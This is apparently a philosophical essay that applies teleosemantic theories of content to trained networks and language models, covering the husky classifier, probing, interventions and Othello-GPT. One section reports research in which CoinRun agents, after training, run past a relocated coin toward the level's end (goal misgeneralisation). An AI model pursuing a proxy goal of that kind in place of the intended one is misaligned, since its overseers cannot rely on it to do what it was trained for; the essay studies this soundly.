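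An account like Neander's gives a different answer, because it bases meaning on what the system had the function of responding to. The classifier responded to bright areas, not to the animals. A frog responds to its prey through light the prey reflects, but the classifier didn't respond to wolves through snow, because a wolf doesn't cause the snow behind it. On this account the score means "snow", or perhaps "light area at the bottom", so it is correct for the husky in the snow. The mistake comes later, when the classifier converts the score into the word "wolf".

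Shea's theory could support reading the score as "wolf", because a correlation between the score and wolves explains why the classifier's answers in training were right. But he also requires a system to succeed robustly, and this one fails when wolves appear without snow or snow appears without wolves. Someone who accepts his conditions might reasonably conclude that labelling wolves never became a function of the classifier.

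The 60 extra photographs show what the classifier responds to. They cannot show what its internal state represents unless we first decide between these theories, because on Millikan's theory a state can represent something the system cannot detect. We can also use "snow" to predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph and "wolf" to describe the standard that its training applied.

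### The coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

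An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because it lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding hazards could explain the small difference. Langosco and colleagues found that their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

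Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it learned from. They make "appears to pursue" precise using *p*(*τ* | *R*), the probability that an agent pursuing reward *R* would produce behaviour *τ*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is pursuing *R*, given *τ*, is proportional to *p*(*τ* | *R*) multiplied by the prior probability of *R*. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same behaviour, so observing the agent there, for however long, does not change their relative probability.

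Further tests supported "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of the agents' behaviour. But the agents also had a second component, the critic, which learned to estimate future reward. The critic had learned to track a location, while the component that chose the moves had learned to follow a direction. So there may be more than one answer to what "the agent" represented, even though a single reward shaped both components.

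A follower of Millikan would say that the states that guided the agent to the right helped in training only because the coin was there, since reaching the wall without it would have earned no reward. On this view, the states mean something like "the coin is that way", and they are false when the coin has moved. This is less awkward than Millikan's verdict that the kimu represent predators they may never have seen, because the coin was on the screen all along. But it explains the test behaviour badly, since the agent runs past a coin in plain view and does not later react as if it had made an error.

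On Neander's approach, the same states are about direction and remain accurate. A state that guides action might also work more like an instruction than a description. In that case, the agent either followed the instruction "go right" perfectly or failed to follow the instruction "get the coin".

It seems best to separate the function of the behaviour from the content of the states that guide it. The function of the agent's running was to reach the coin, because coins produced the reward that shaped it. The guiding states were about direction, because the agent used direction. So when the coin is moved, the agent fails at its task, but its states are not false. The same reading fits the classifier, whose task was to label wolves but whose score was about snow. Millikan would object that this gives up the connection between content and success that motivated teleosemantics, and on her version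 of the theory it does.

Changing the training data can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level later found coins anywhere. When running right sometimes misses the coin, a network that fails to distinguish "coin on the right" from "coin elsewhere" earns less reward, and proponents of different teleosemantic theories have a reason to agree that its category means "coin". But a few exceptions are not always enough. When the reward was a piece of cheese in the corner of a maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

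### Ease and order of learning

When two properties predict the reward equally well, the reward doesn't determine which one the network uses. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues expect networks in general to prefer whichever property is simpler or better suited to the architecture.

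How easy a property is to learn also affects how strongly a network represents it, even when the network has learned easy and hard properties equally well. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new strings, and each property determined exactly one output. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%.

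Part of the reason is that networks learn easy properties first. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A hard property can also be computed in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations, so its effects are spread across more patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first and also counted every pattern of the relevant digits, the gap disappeared. A property present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers that output several properties in sequence, the earlier ones were generally more prominent.

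These tendencies have exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to name the colour, texture and shape of objects. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, since colour was the easiest to learn. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although colour was still the easiest for them to learn.

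A preference for simple representations can work against the objective for a while. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated tokens from five hidden processes, with each token encoding one output from each process. Tracking all five jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take 10. After training, nearly all the variation in the transformers' representations lay in about 11 dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar separation for two processes that influence each other. Shai and colleagues then added noise, so that separate tracking lost information useful for prediction. The transformers still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, merging contexts even though the loss penalised this, and expanded only later.

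Ease of learning can help explain how a state arose, but it isn't the state's function. On Neander's theory, it affects the state's content because it influences which property the state comes to respond to, while on Millikan's theory it doesn't affect content as long as the conditions for success stay the same.

Researchers who look for the largest patterns in a network's activations will find the easy categories and may miss others that matter as much to its output. Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that large models converge on one picture of reality. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 follow-up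 study in which many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. The similarities that remained were more local.

### Contents without a human name

People chose the descriptions "snow", "coin" and "move right". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learned contents may be partly or wholly alien, because what counts as success for a network differs from what counts as success for any animal.

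Belief states are a plausible example. A point in the Mess3 triangle might correspond to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three hidden states of an obscure process. We can describe that content exactly in mathematical terms, but no ordinary concept matches it. A more familiar example is a category that cuts across human ones, such as "snow or pale ground low in the picture".

Allowing such contents risks bringing back the disjunction problem, because a researcher could count everything that activates a state as part of its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that any theory of content for networks must distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how error is possible. They add that the theory should help predict what happens when someone alters the states.

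One way to apply this requirement is to count a distinction as part of a state's content only if merging the cases it separates would have increased the loss, or reduced the reward, during training. If none of the husky classifier's 20 training photographs showed pale ground without snow, training gave the classifier no reason to group such ground with snow or to keep the two apart. Its response to pale ground is then a side effect of how it learned, and its content on that point is unsettled rather than alien. Some apparently strange categories in trained networks may be of this kind.

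Other evidence suggests that learned categories need not be strange. The transformers in Shai and colleagues' 2026 experiments recovered the five hidden processes, although no token showed that there were five. Networks may likewise recover many of the distinctions people draw, because those distinctions shape what people write. But Shai and colleagues knew what to look for because they had built the processes themselves, and nobody has a comparable list of the parts of the world that influence ordinary text.

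## Text prediction and the world

Pre-training makes a model more likely to predict "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" when the training text continues that way, and nothing in the procedure checks whether Warsaw is the capital. But people wrote the text, and most of them wrote "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital. An internal state that helps the model predict the word could therefore have the function of tracking which city is the capital, or only of tracking what people write about it.

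### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn what language means from text alone. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering A itself, with signals like those B would have sent. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts without having connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

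The argument has four premises:

1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, that is, the signals and their order.
2. The meaning of a message is a relation between its form and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. Patterns among the forms are not enough to learn that relation.
4. A language model trained only on text also receives only form.

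It follows that neither the octopus nor the model learns what "coconut" means, however good its replies are.

Williams notes that Bender and Koller asked whether a model understands language, which is a different question from whether one of its internal states is about coconuts. But the octopus story raises the same difficulty for internal states. If nothing connects the octopus to coconuts, it is hard to see how anything inside it could represent them. Williams adds that the story is most persuasive to people who think only causal or informational links can connect a state to the world.

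### The imprint of the world on text

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that form and meaning are not so separate, because the world leaves an "imprint" on what people write. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. Writers may well mention red together with orange more often than with green. A reader who knew only these patterns would still have some information about the order of events and the similarity of colours.

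There is evidence that language models pick up such information. In a 2021 experiment that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave three text-trained models prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They then compared the distances between the resulting activations with the distances between the colours in a coordinate system based on human colour perception. The two sets of distances matched modestly, but more closely than chance would explain.

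People can refer to enriched uranium even if they know about it only from others, so a long chain of speakers and writers doesn't by itself prevent reference. But someone who hears about uranium for the first time already has thoughts about metal, weight and danger, and has encountered some of these things directly. A model trained on text starts with no such thoughts or experience. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from biological systems because they depend completely on human intermediaries. It remains an open question whether reference can pass to a system that has only testimony.

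Coelho Mollo and Millière also use a thought experiment to ask whether the restriction to text is the obstacle. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people perceive and do throughout their lives. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. This network would associate the word "coconut" with the look, weight and taste of a coconut. But like a language model, it would have learned from records of people's dealings with the world, without having any of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this network and a language model differ in how much information their data carry about the world, which is a difference of degree.

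Someone convinced by the octopus argument could answer that the second network doesn't refer to coconuts either. That is consistent, but then the problem would be learning to predict records of any kind, not text in particular.

Williams raises a difficulty that applies to words in particular. People constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This weakens the comparison with a frog, whose internal state usually occurs when there is prey in front of it. The difficulty matters less for general facts, because thousands of remarks about absent coconuts can still carry the information that coconuts grow on palms.

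Even if text links a model indirectly to the world, teleosemantics also requires a function. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) grants that a model's links to the world are much like many of our own, but argues that the difficulty is whether training on text could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

### Predicting tokens and tracking their source

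Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at it depends only on the text. Ultimate functions are broader goals that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. If a model had an ultimate function of this kind, its states would be judged against something outside language, so they could misrepresent the world.

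In pre-training, though, any world-involving function must serve the proximate function of predicting text. The feedback depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so nothing the prediction goes on to achieve can affect the weights. If pre-training gives a state inside the model the function of tracking the world, it must be because tracking the world helps the model as a whole to predict text.

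Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training should favour internal states that track the situation a sentence describes. There are far more sentences than there are situations for them to describe. "The glass slid off the table" and "she knocked her tumbler onto the tiles" describe much the same situation, and both make a mention of broken glass more likely. A model has too few weights to store a separate prediction for every possible sentence, but one that infers the situation and predicts from it will do well even on sentences that were not in its training data. Training then keeps the states that track the situation because of the information they carry.

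In noughts and crosses, for example, players can make the first four moves in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 different orders, which lead to only 756 positions. A model that reads lists of moves and tracks the position can treat all the orders that lead to one position alike. If it had to predict only which fifth moves are legal, it could track even less, because legality depends only on which squares are full, and there are just 126 ways to fill four squares. It would also need to track whose marks are where if it had to predict when the game ends or which moves a good player will choose. To predict text, a model therefore needs to track only the details of the text's source that affect the text.

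The 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* treated models trained only to predict text as less obvious candidates for reference. In the 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference, though they say this "more tentatively" than they make their argument from post-training. They consider it most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where there is some experimental evidence, most famously from a network called Othello-GPT.

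The rules of a game determine which moves can come next in a list of moves, but what people write about Poland depends on what they believe and want to say. They may be wrong, joking or writing a novel. So the hidden state that best predicts their words might be their beliefs, and the facts might matter only because they influence those beliefs.

The other difference is that a complete list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas no text determines which city is the capital of Poland. This weakens the board-game examples, because a state that tracks the position also tracks something about the earlier text, and a sceptic can describe it as a clever summary of what the model has read. These examples are the strongest support for the argument from pre-training, but they are also the cases where the world and the text are hardest to tell apart.

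Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models with no post-training can also acquire world-involving functions through the prompt. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical codes, and the model then produced fairly good codes for other colour words. Whether a code is right depends on the colour, so the task has a standard outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model temporarily acquires a world-involving function, and cite work suggesting that learning from a prompt resembles gradient descent, though the weights don't change. This argument seems weaker than the argument from economy. Nothing corrects the model's new answers or preserves an internal state because it produced a right one, so the standard appears to come from the person who wrote the prompt.

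### Representing facts about words

If training rewards only word prediction, the simplest conclusion is that the model's states are about words. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a conclusion of this kind through a detailed analysis of Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Word2Vec gives each word a single vector, called an embedding, and adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting which words occur near one another. According to the abstract that Umeå University published for a talk by Mallory, the algorithm is a relatively simple place to begin applying teleosemantics to language models because it has no attention heads and no fine-tuning.

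Mallory uses a consumer-based theory like Millikan's and classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, as a beaver's tail-slap does. On Mallory's account, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears, so the vector for "coffee" would mean roughly that "coffee" occurs around certain other words. Mallory also argues that embeddings represent systematically, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to a transformation of what they represent.

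This approach let the frog's state mean "frog food" because the frog's snap succeeded only if there was food. Using the vector for "coffee" succeeded if the word had those neighbours, whatever coffee was like, so on this approach the vector's meaning concerns only words.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a similar claim about whole language models. It argues that they have serious difficulty meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that activation vectors and features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. On this account, later training redirects them towards human beliefs, but they do not represent the world at either stage.

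*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues more directly from the training task that, because models learn to predict tokens throughout training, any implicit beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. This conclusion does not follow. Natural selection always favoured frogs for leaving descendants, yet no teleosemanticist thinks that a frog's prey-detector is about descendants. A part's content depends on how it contributed to the success of the whole. To show that a state is about correlations between tokens, one would have to show that it contributed by tracking those correlations rather than something that gives rise to them.

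Cojocariu gives a better reason for treating frogs and models differently. The cases that made teleosemantics credible involve creatures that have no language and whose functions, such as feeding and fleeing, put them in contact with the things they represent. A system selected for linguistic adequacy inherits its only connection with the world from people who had contact with it. This objection doesn't assume that every part of a text predictor must be about text. Its strength depends on whether an inherited connection can explain anything on its own.

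The phrase "co-occurrence statistics" is also ambiguous. It can mean which words tend to appear near each other, as in Word2Vec. That is too narrow for modern models, whose activations depend on a whole passage and, in the experiments on artificial processes, reflected hidden sources that no token referred to. It can also mean the probability of every token after every possible context. Any good predictor captures those probabilities in some sense, but it might do so partly by tracking the capital of Poland. Mallory's later piece on the Brains Blog starts from the cautious suggestion that networks may represent their training data "or more general features of that data". Those features could include the situations that produced the data.

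The choice of training text also matters. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant points out that developers typically remove repeated paragraphs, texts containing blacklisted words, and texts that a program judges to be of low quality, for example because they are too unlike Wikipedia. Ruyant argues that a model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts constructed by its makers, in the way that a map represents a city for its users. This doesn't settle what an activation inside the model is about. But because the model learns from the text its developers chose to keep, "what people write" is already a simplification on the text-based view.

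### Moving the capital to Kraków

Williams separates facts from text by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news doesn't spread for a while, so most people keep completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it also keeps producing "Warsaw".

If the state behind the model's outdated answer, "Warsaw", represents how the sentence usually continues, then both the state and the prediction are still correct. On this view, nothing in the model is mistaken. A person who says "Warsaw" because they haven't heard the news has made a false claim, but the model has correctly predicted a word, and the falsehood arises only when a reader takes that word as an answer.

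If the state represents which city is the capital, it is now false. Anyone who defends this reading must accept that the model succeeds at its task through a state that misrepresents the world, and that pre-training would never have penalized the error. This is possible, because a state's function depends on its history. The reading is harder to defend if training continues on text that still gives Warsaw as the capital, because the loss would then keep preserving the state even though it no longer matched the facts. On theories that base function on recent history, as with the penguin's flippers, the state's function would eventually become tracking the text, if it wasn't that already.

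An intermediate reading is that the state represents what people believe the capital to be, in which case it remains correct until they hear the news.

Williams holds that a purely pre-trained model's task is to produce probable text, so "Warsaw" still counts as a success. True and probable answers usually coincided in training, but the weights changed according to probability. If the most probable continuation was false, its falsehood did not affect those changes.

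A fly feeds the frog directly, whereas Poland's capital affects the model only by affecting what people write. A defender of the world-based reading might object that the frog's case seems just as indirect, since the frog responds to a fly only through light. But the two cases differ when the input stays the same. If we remove the fly and keep the light reaching the frog's eye the same, the frog snaps and gets nothing to eat. If we move Poland's capital and keep the training text the same, the model's loss doesn't change. This difference counts heavily against giving the whole model the task of stating Poland's capital, but it doesn't yet show what each of the model's internal states is about.

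### World-tracking steps inside a text predictor

A novelist writing dialogue for a character who is bad at geography has to choose plausible wrong answers, and knowing the right ones helps. Williams suggests that a language model might work similarly. If the context calls for text by someone who knows little geography, the model could first represent the actual capital of Poland and then shift its prediction away from it. The whole system would still have the task of producing probable text, but one of its states would have the function of corresponding to the facts. Alternatively, the model might go straight from patterns in the use of "Poland" to patterns in the use of "Warsaw", without representing the capital itself.

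The finding that a model's internal arrangement of colours or cities resembles the real one is compatible with both possibilities, because the arrangement might match the statistics of colour words, which in turn match the colours. Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the match with the world. To do so, its later processing must be sensitive to the relations within the arrangement. Slight differences in colour between a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in the person's surroundings, but the brain doesn't exploit that match because nothing in it responds to those differences. The model's success must also depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones.

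Williams proposes testing which match matters by changing a model's activations where facts and word patterns diverge. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could alter a layer's geometry to fit the real capitals better, and separately alter it to fit the word patterns better. If the model relies on the real relations, the first change should improve its predictions more. For a purely pre-trained model, better predictions are those that give higher probability to the tokens that are actually probable, over a wide range of contexts, even where those tokens make a statement false.

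In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate programs, to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models clearly worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models used the spatial arrangement of cities in their activations. But Williams notes that Chen and colleagues measured success by whether answers were true, although training had rewarded the models for probable answers. They also did not compare these changes with ones that fitted the word patterns instead.

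Even a clear result from Williams's experiment would not rule out the intermediate reading. A country's capital affects text almost entirely through what writers believe about it, so a state that matches the real capitals also matches what informed people think the capitals are. Other facts affect text in other ways. Long before anyone knew about vitamin C, ships' surgeons could record what sailors ate and who fell ill with scurvy. A model learning to predict such records would do better if one of its states tracked the lack of the vitamin, even though none of the writers had any belief about it. The deficiency would explain why that state was useful more directly than the writers' beliefs or the words they usually used together.

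## Evidence that internal categories are used

A text predictor could in principle have a state that tracks which city is a country's capital. To show that a real model has one, researchers must find the state and determine what the model does with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into experimental tests. Activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if they could in principle get the property wrong. Harding intends these conditions to be adaptable to different theories of content, including Millikan's and Neander's.

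### Decoding a property

To test a model for information about grammatical number, researchers run several thousand sentences through it and record its activation vector at one layer for each sentence. They label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train a probe to predict the label from the vector, without changing the model's weights. They then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

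The probe's loss on those sentences sets a minimum for the information in the activations. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, that information is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. When singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. No probe can have an expected loss below the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number.

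A probe's success is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, even if the model had never done so. Many researchers respond by using simple probes, often linear ones. They also check that a probe of the same design cannot learn randomly assigned labels, which it could do only by memorising them. *Information-Theoretic Probing* opposes these limits on the grounds that probing for structure is no different from learning the task. It recommends using the best probe available.

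Those who favor unrestricted probes and those who favor linear probes seem to want to measure different things. Baker and colleagues distinguish the information a state carries from whether that information is in a usable format. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain must process them further before it can easily use that information. An unrestricted probe measures how much information there is, while a linear probe tests whether later layers could easily extract it. Neither probe shows that later layers actually use the information.

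### Changing the activations

Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to reduce that information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If researchers remove the information about number and the model then gives both verbs the same probability, it seems to have been using that information. But the change might have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, which could have the same effect. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results after the change as before. Experimenters can't check every property, so they have to choose the most plausible alternatives to check. They can also compare the result with the effect of random changes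 of the same size.

Researchers can change how a model represents a property in several ways. They can replace an activation with one from a sentence that differs only in that property, but such pairs are rare outside simple cases, and the method assumes that the model represented the second sentence correctly. They can train a linear probe to detect the property, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe can detect it. This may delete other information too, and a nonlinear probe may still detect the property. Or they can adjust the activation by gradient descent until a probe gives a chosen answer.

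If changing an activation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may have compensated for the change. A large effect might only mean that the change pushed the activation far outside its normal range.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting a model's internal state and checking whether its output improves. In a hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, and keeps everything else the same. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

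The result of this test depends on the task. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków and researchers changed the model's state from Warsaw to Kraków, the model would predict what people write less accurately but state the capital correctly. Harding allows the researcher to stipulate the task. Williams objects that the system's training history should determine it. Stipulating a task is reasonable for an engineer who wants to explain a particular failure, but it makes the content depend on the engineer's choice, which teleosemantics was supposed to prevent.

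*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirements that a representation must be able to be wrong and that it must be linked to a particular task. It points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. A map with most of its streets in the wrong place will get someone home if the one route they take is right. That is a good reason not to equate error with failure. But the possibility of error still matters for deciding whether the state represents the city or the word, because the two readings differ over when the state is wrong.

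### Colours, places and dates

Comparing colour words with colours tests only whether a model contains information about colour, not whether it uses that information. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They located the samples in a coordinate system where distance corresponds to perceived difference, and placed each of the 18 most common colour words at the average position of the samples given that name. They then put the words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded language models' activations.

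The researchers ranked pairs of colour words by similarity, once using the activations and once using the colour system, and compared the two rankings. Their measure is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match was no longer statistically significant.

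Abdou and colleagues also tested fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, and it scored 0.23. A table of which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. They conclude that large models encode the structure "markedly better" than simple ones, but BERT's advantage over fastText on this measure is tiny. The gap was somewhat larger when they fitted a linear map from activations to colour coordinates, with BERT scoring 0.76 and fastText 0.72. Fairly simple word statistics therefore seem to account for much of the match with colour perception, so the match is weak evidence that a model tracks colours and not just the use of colour words.

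In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe reached an *R*² of 0.91 on places not used in its training, and a nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. Probes also predicted when historical figures died (0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89), but they did much worse on places within New York City (0.36), many of which are obscure. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced it considerably.

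Such a probe could be supplying the map itself. If the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe could learn where the countries are and place every city at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would score 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to position places in a missing country correctly relative to others, but with the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and the probe has memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same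 result.

They also say that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To begin testing whether it does, they looked for individual neurons whose activity varies with place or time and ran some basic interventions on them.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's data and the smallest Llama-2 model, with a method that looks for curved arrangements as well as straight directions. It fits a curve to the release dates of 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020, and a surface to the positions of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The curve and surface describe the arrangement more fully than a single direction for "later" or "further north", but they don't show whether the model's success depends on that arrangement.

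### Capitals and coordinates

Williams sets two conditions for a system to exploit a match between its internal arrangement and the world. Later processing must respond to the arrangement (causal sensitivity), and a closer match must improve performance (success relevance). For example, distances between a frog's patterns of neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its patterns, which would meet the first condition, the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies.

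Williams treats the experiment on capital cities as evidence of causal sensitivity, since adding one vector moved the model from a country to its capital in many cases. Merullo and colleagues applied the same procedure to two other tasks, capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense:

| Task | Correct answer came first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
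| Capitalising words | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Forming the past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the vector often failed for capitals because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, especially countries that people rarely write about. If so, the failures should cluster around countries whose capitals the model could not name anyway. The vector failed less often for the capitals of American states, in about 20% of cases.

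The mechanism also seems specific to recall, since removing some of the layers responsible for such updates did comparatively little harm when the answer was already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, as each country is generally paired with one capital.

But the same mechanism also capitalises words, a relation that concerns only how people write them, and it does this more reliably than it finds capital cities. So the mechanism shows that the model responds to a regular difference between vectors, whether that difference corresponds to something in the world or only in text.

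Results from larger models are mixed. Merullo and colleagues saw the same sequence, first the country and then its capital, in models of up to 176 billion weights, and it was clearer in larger models. When they repeated the intervention on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, the effect on capitalisation was strong but the effect on capital cities was smaller. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tests this kind of arithmetic separately in the parts of activation space for concepts and for tokens. This separation is useful because a vector that ignores spelling cannot just relate strings of letters, though it could still relate the ways people use "Poland" and "Warsaw".

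The city-coordinates experiment in Chen and colleagues' *More than Correlation* (2023) comes closer to testing success relevance. The models got worse at naming a city's country when the researchers moved the activations away from the city's real position, and slightly better when they moved them closer. The decline alone would be weak evidence, because disturbing the activations in almost any direction might make answers worse. The improvement is stronger evidence, because mere damage would not have helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the model was already close to its best performance, which would mean, in Harding's terms, that there was little error to correct.

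Even so, the experiment does not show that the models use geography. For example, moving Tokyo's estimated position far enough also moves it out of Japan, so the change might have worked by altering a feature for the country. The evidence would be more convincing if moving a city within its own country changed the models' answers about which other cities are nearby.

### Board games, routes and orbits

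Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a model passing all three of Harding's tests. Li and colleagues trained this transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and never showed it a board. Probes could still recover from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board. An incorrect internal state therefore leads to incorrect predictions, as we would expect if the state can misrepresent the position.

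Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to recover the board well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes were enough if they classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A model's learned categories may differ from human ones, so a probe that performs poorly may only show that the researcher chose the wrong labels, as black and white were here.

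*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT as a case study and notes that, if representation only required carrying information, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world. The interventions on Othello-GPT provide stronger evidence because they show that the model also uses the information it carries. In pretrained language models, Balcells and colleagues (2026) found that changing the states that tracked a hidden process shifted the models' predictions accordingly. But those processes were artificial, and Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules.

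Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that language models have encoded simplified worlds reasonably well but struggled with more complex ones. For the second point, they cite Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that do not exist. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours.

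Part of the test was whether a model treats different routes to the same junction alike. Two journeys that have reached the same place and share a destination can continue with the same turns. A model with an accurate map would allow the same turns after both, but one that had learned only which turns tend to follow which might not. Checking one turn at a time could miss the difference, because a model can produce a legal turn without tracking its exact location.

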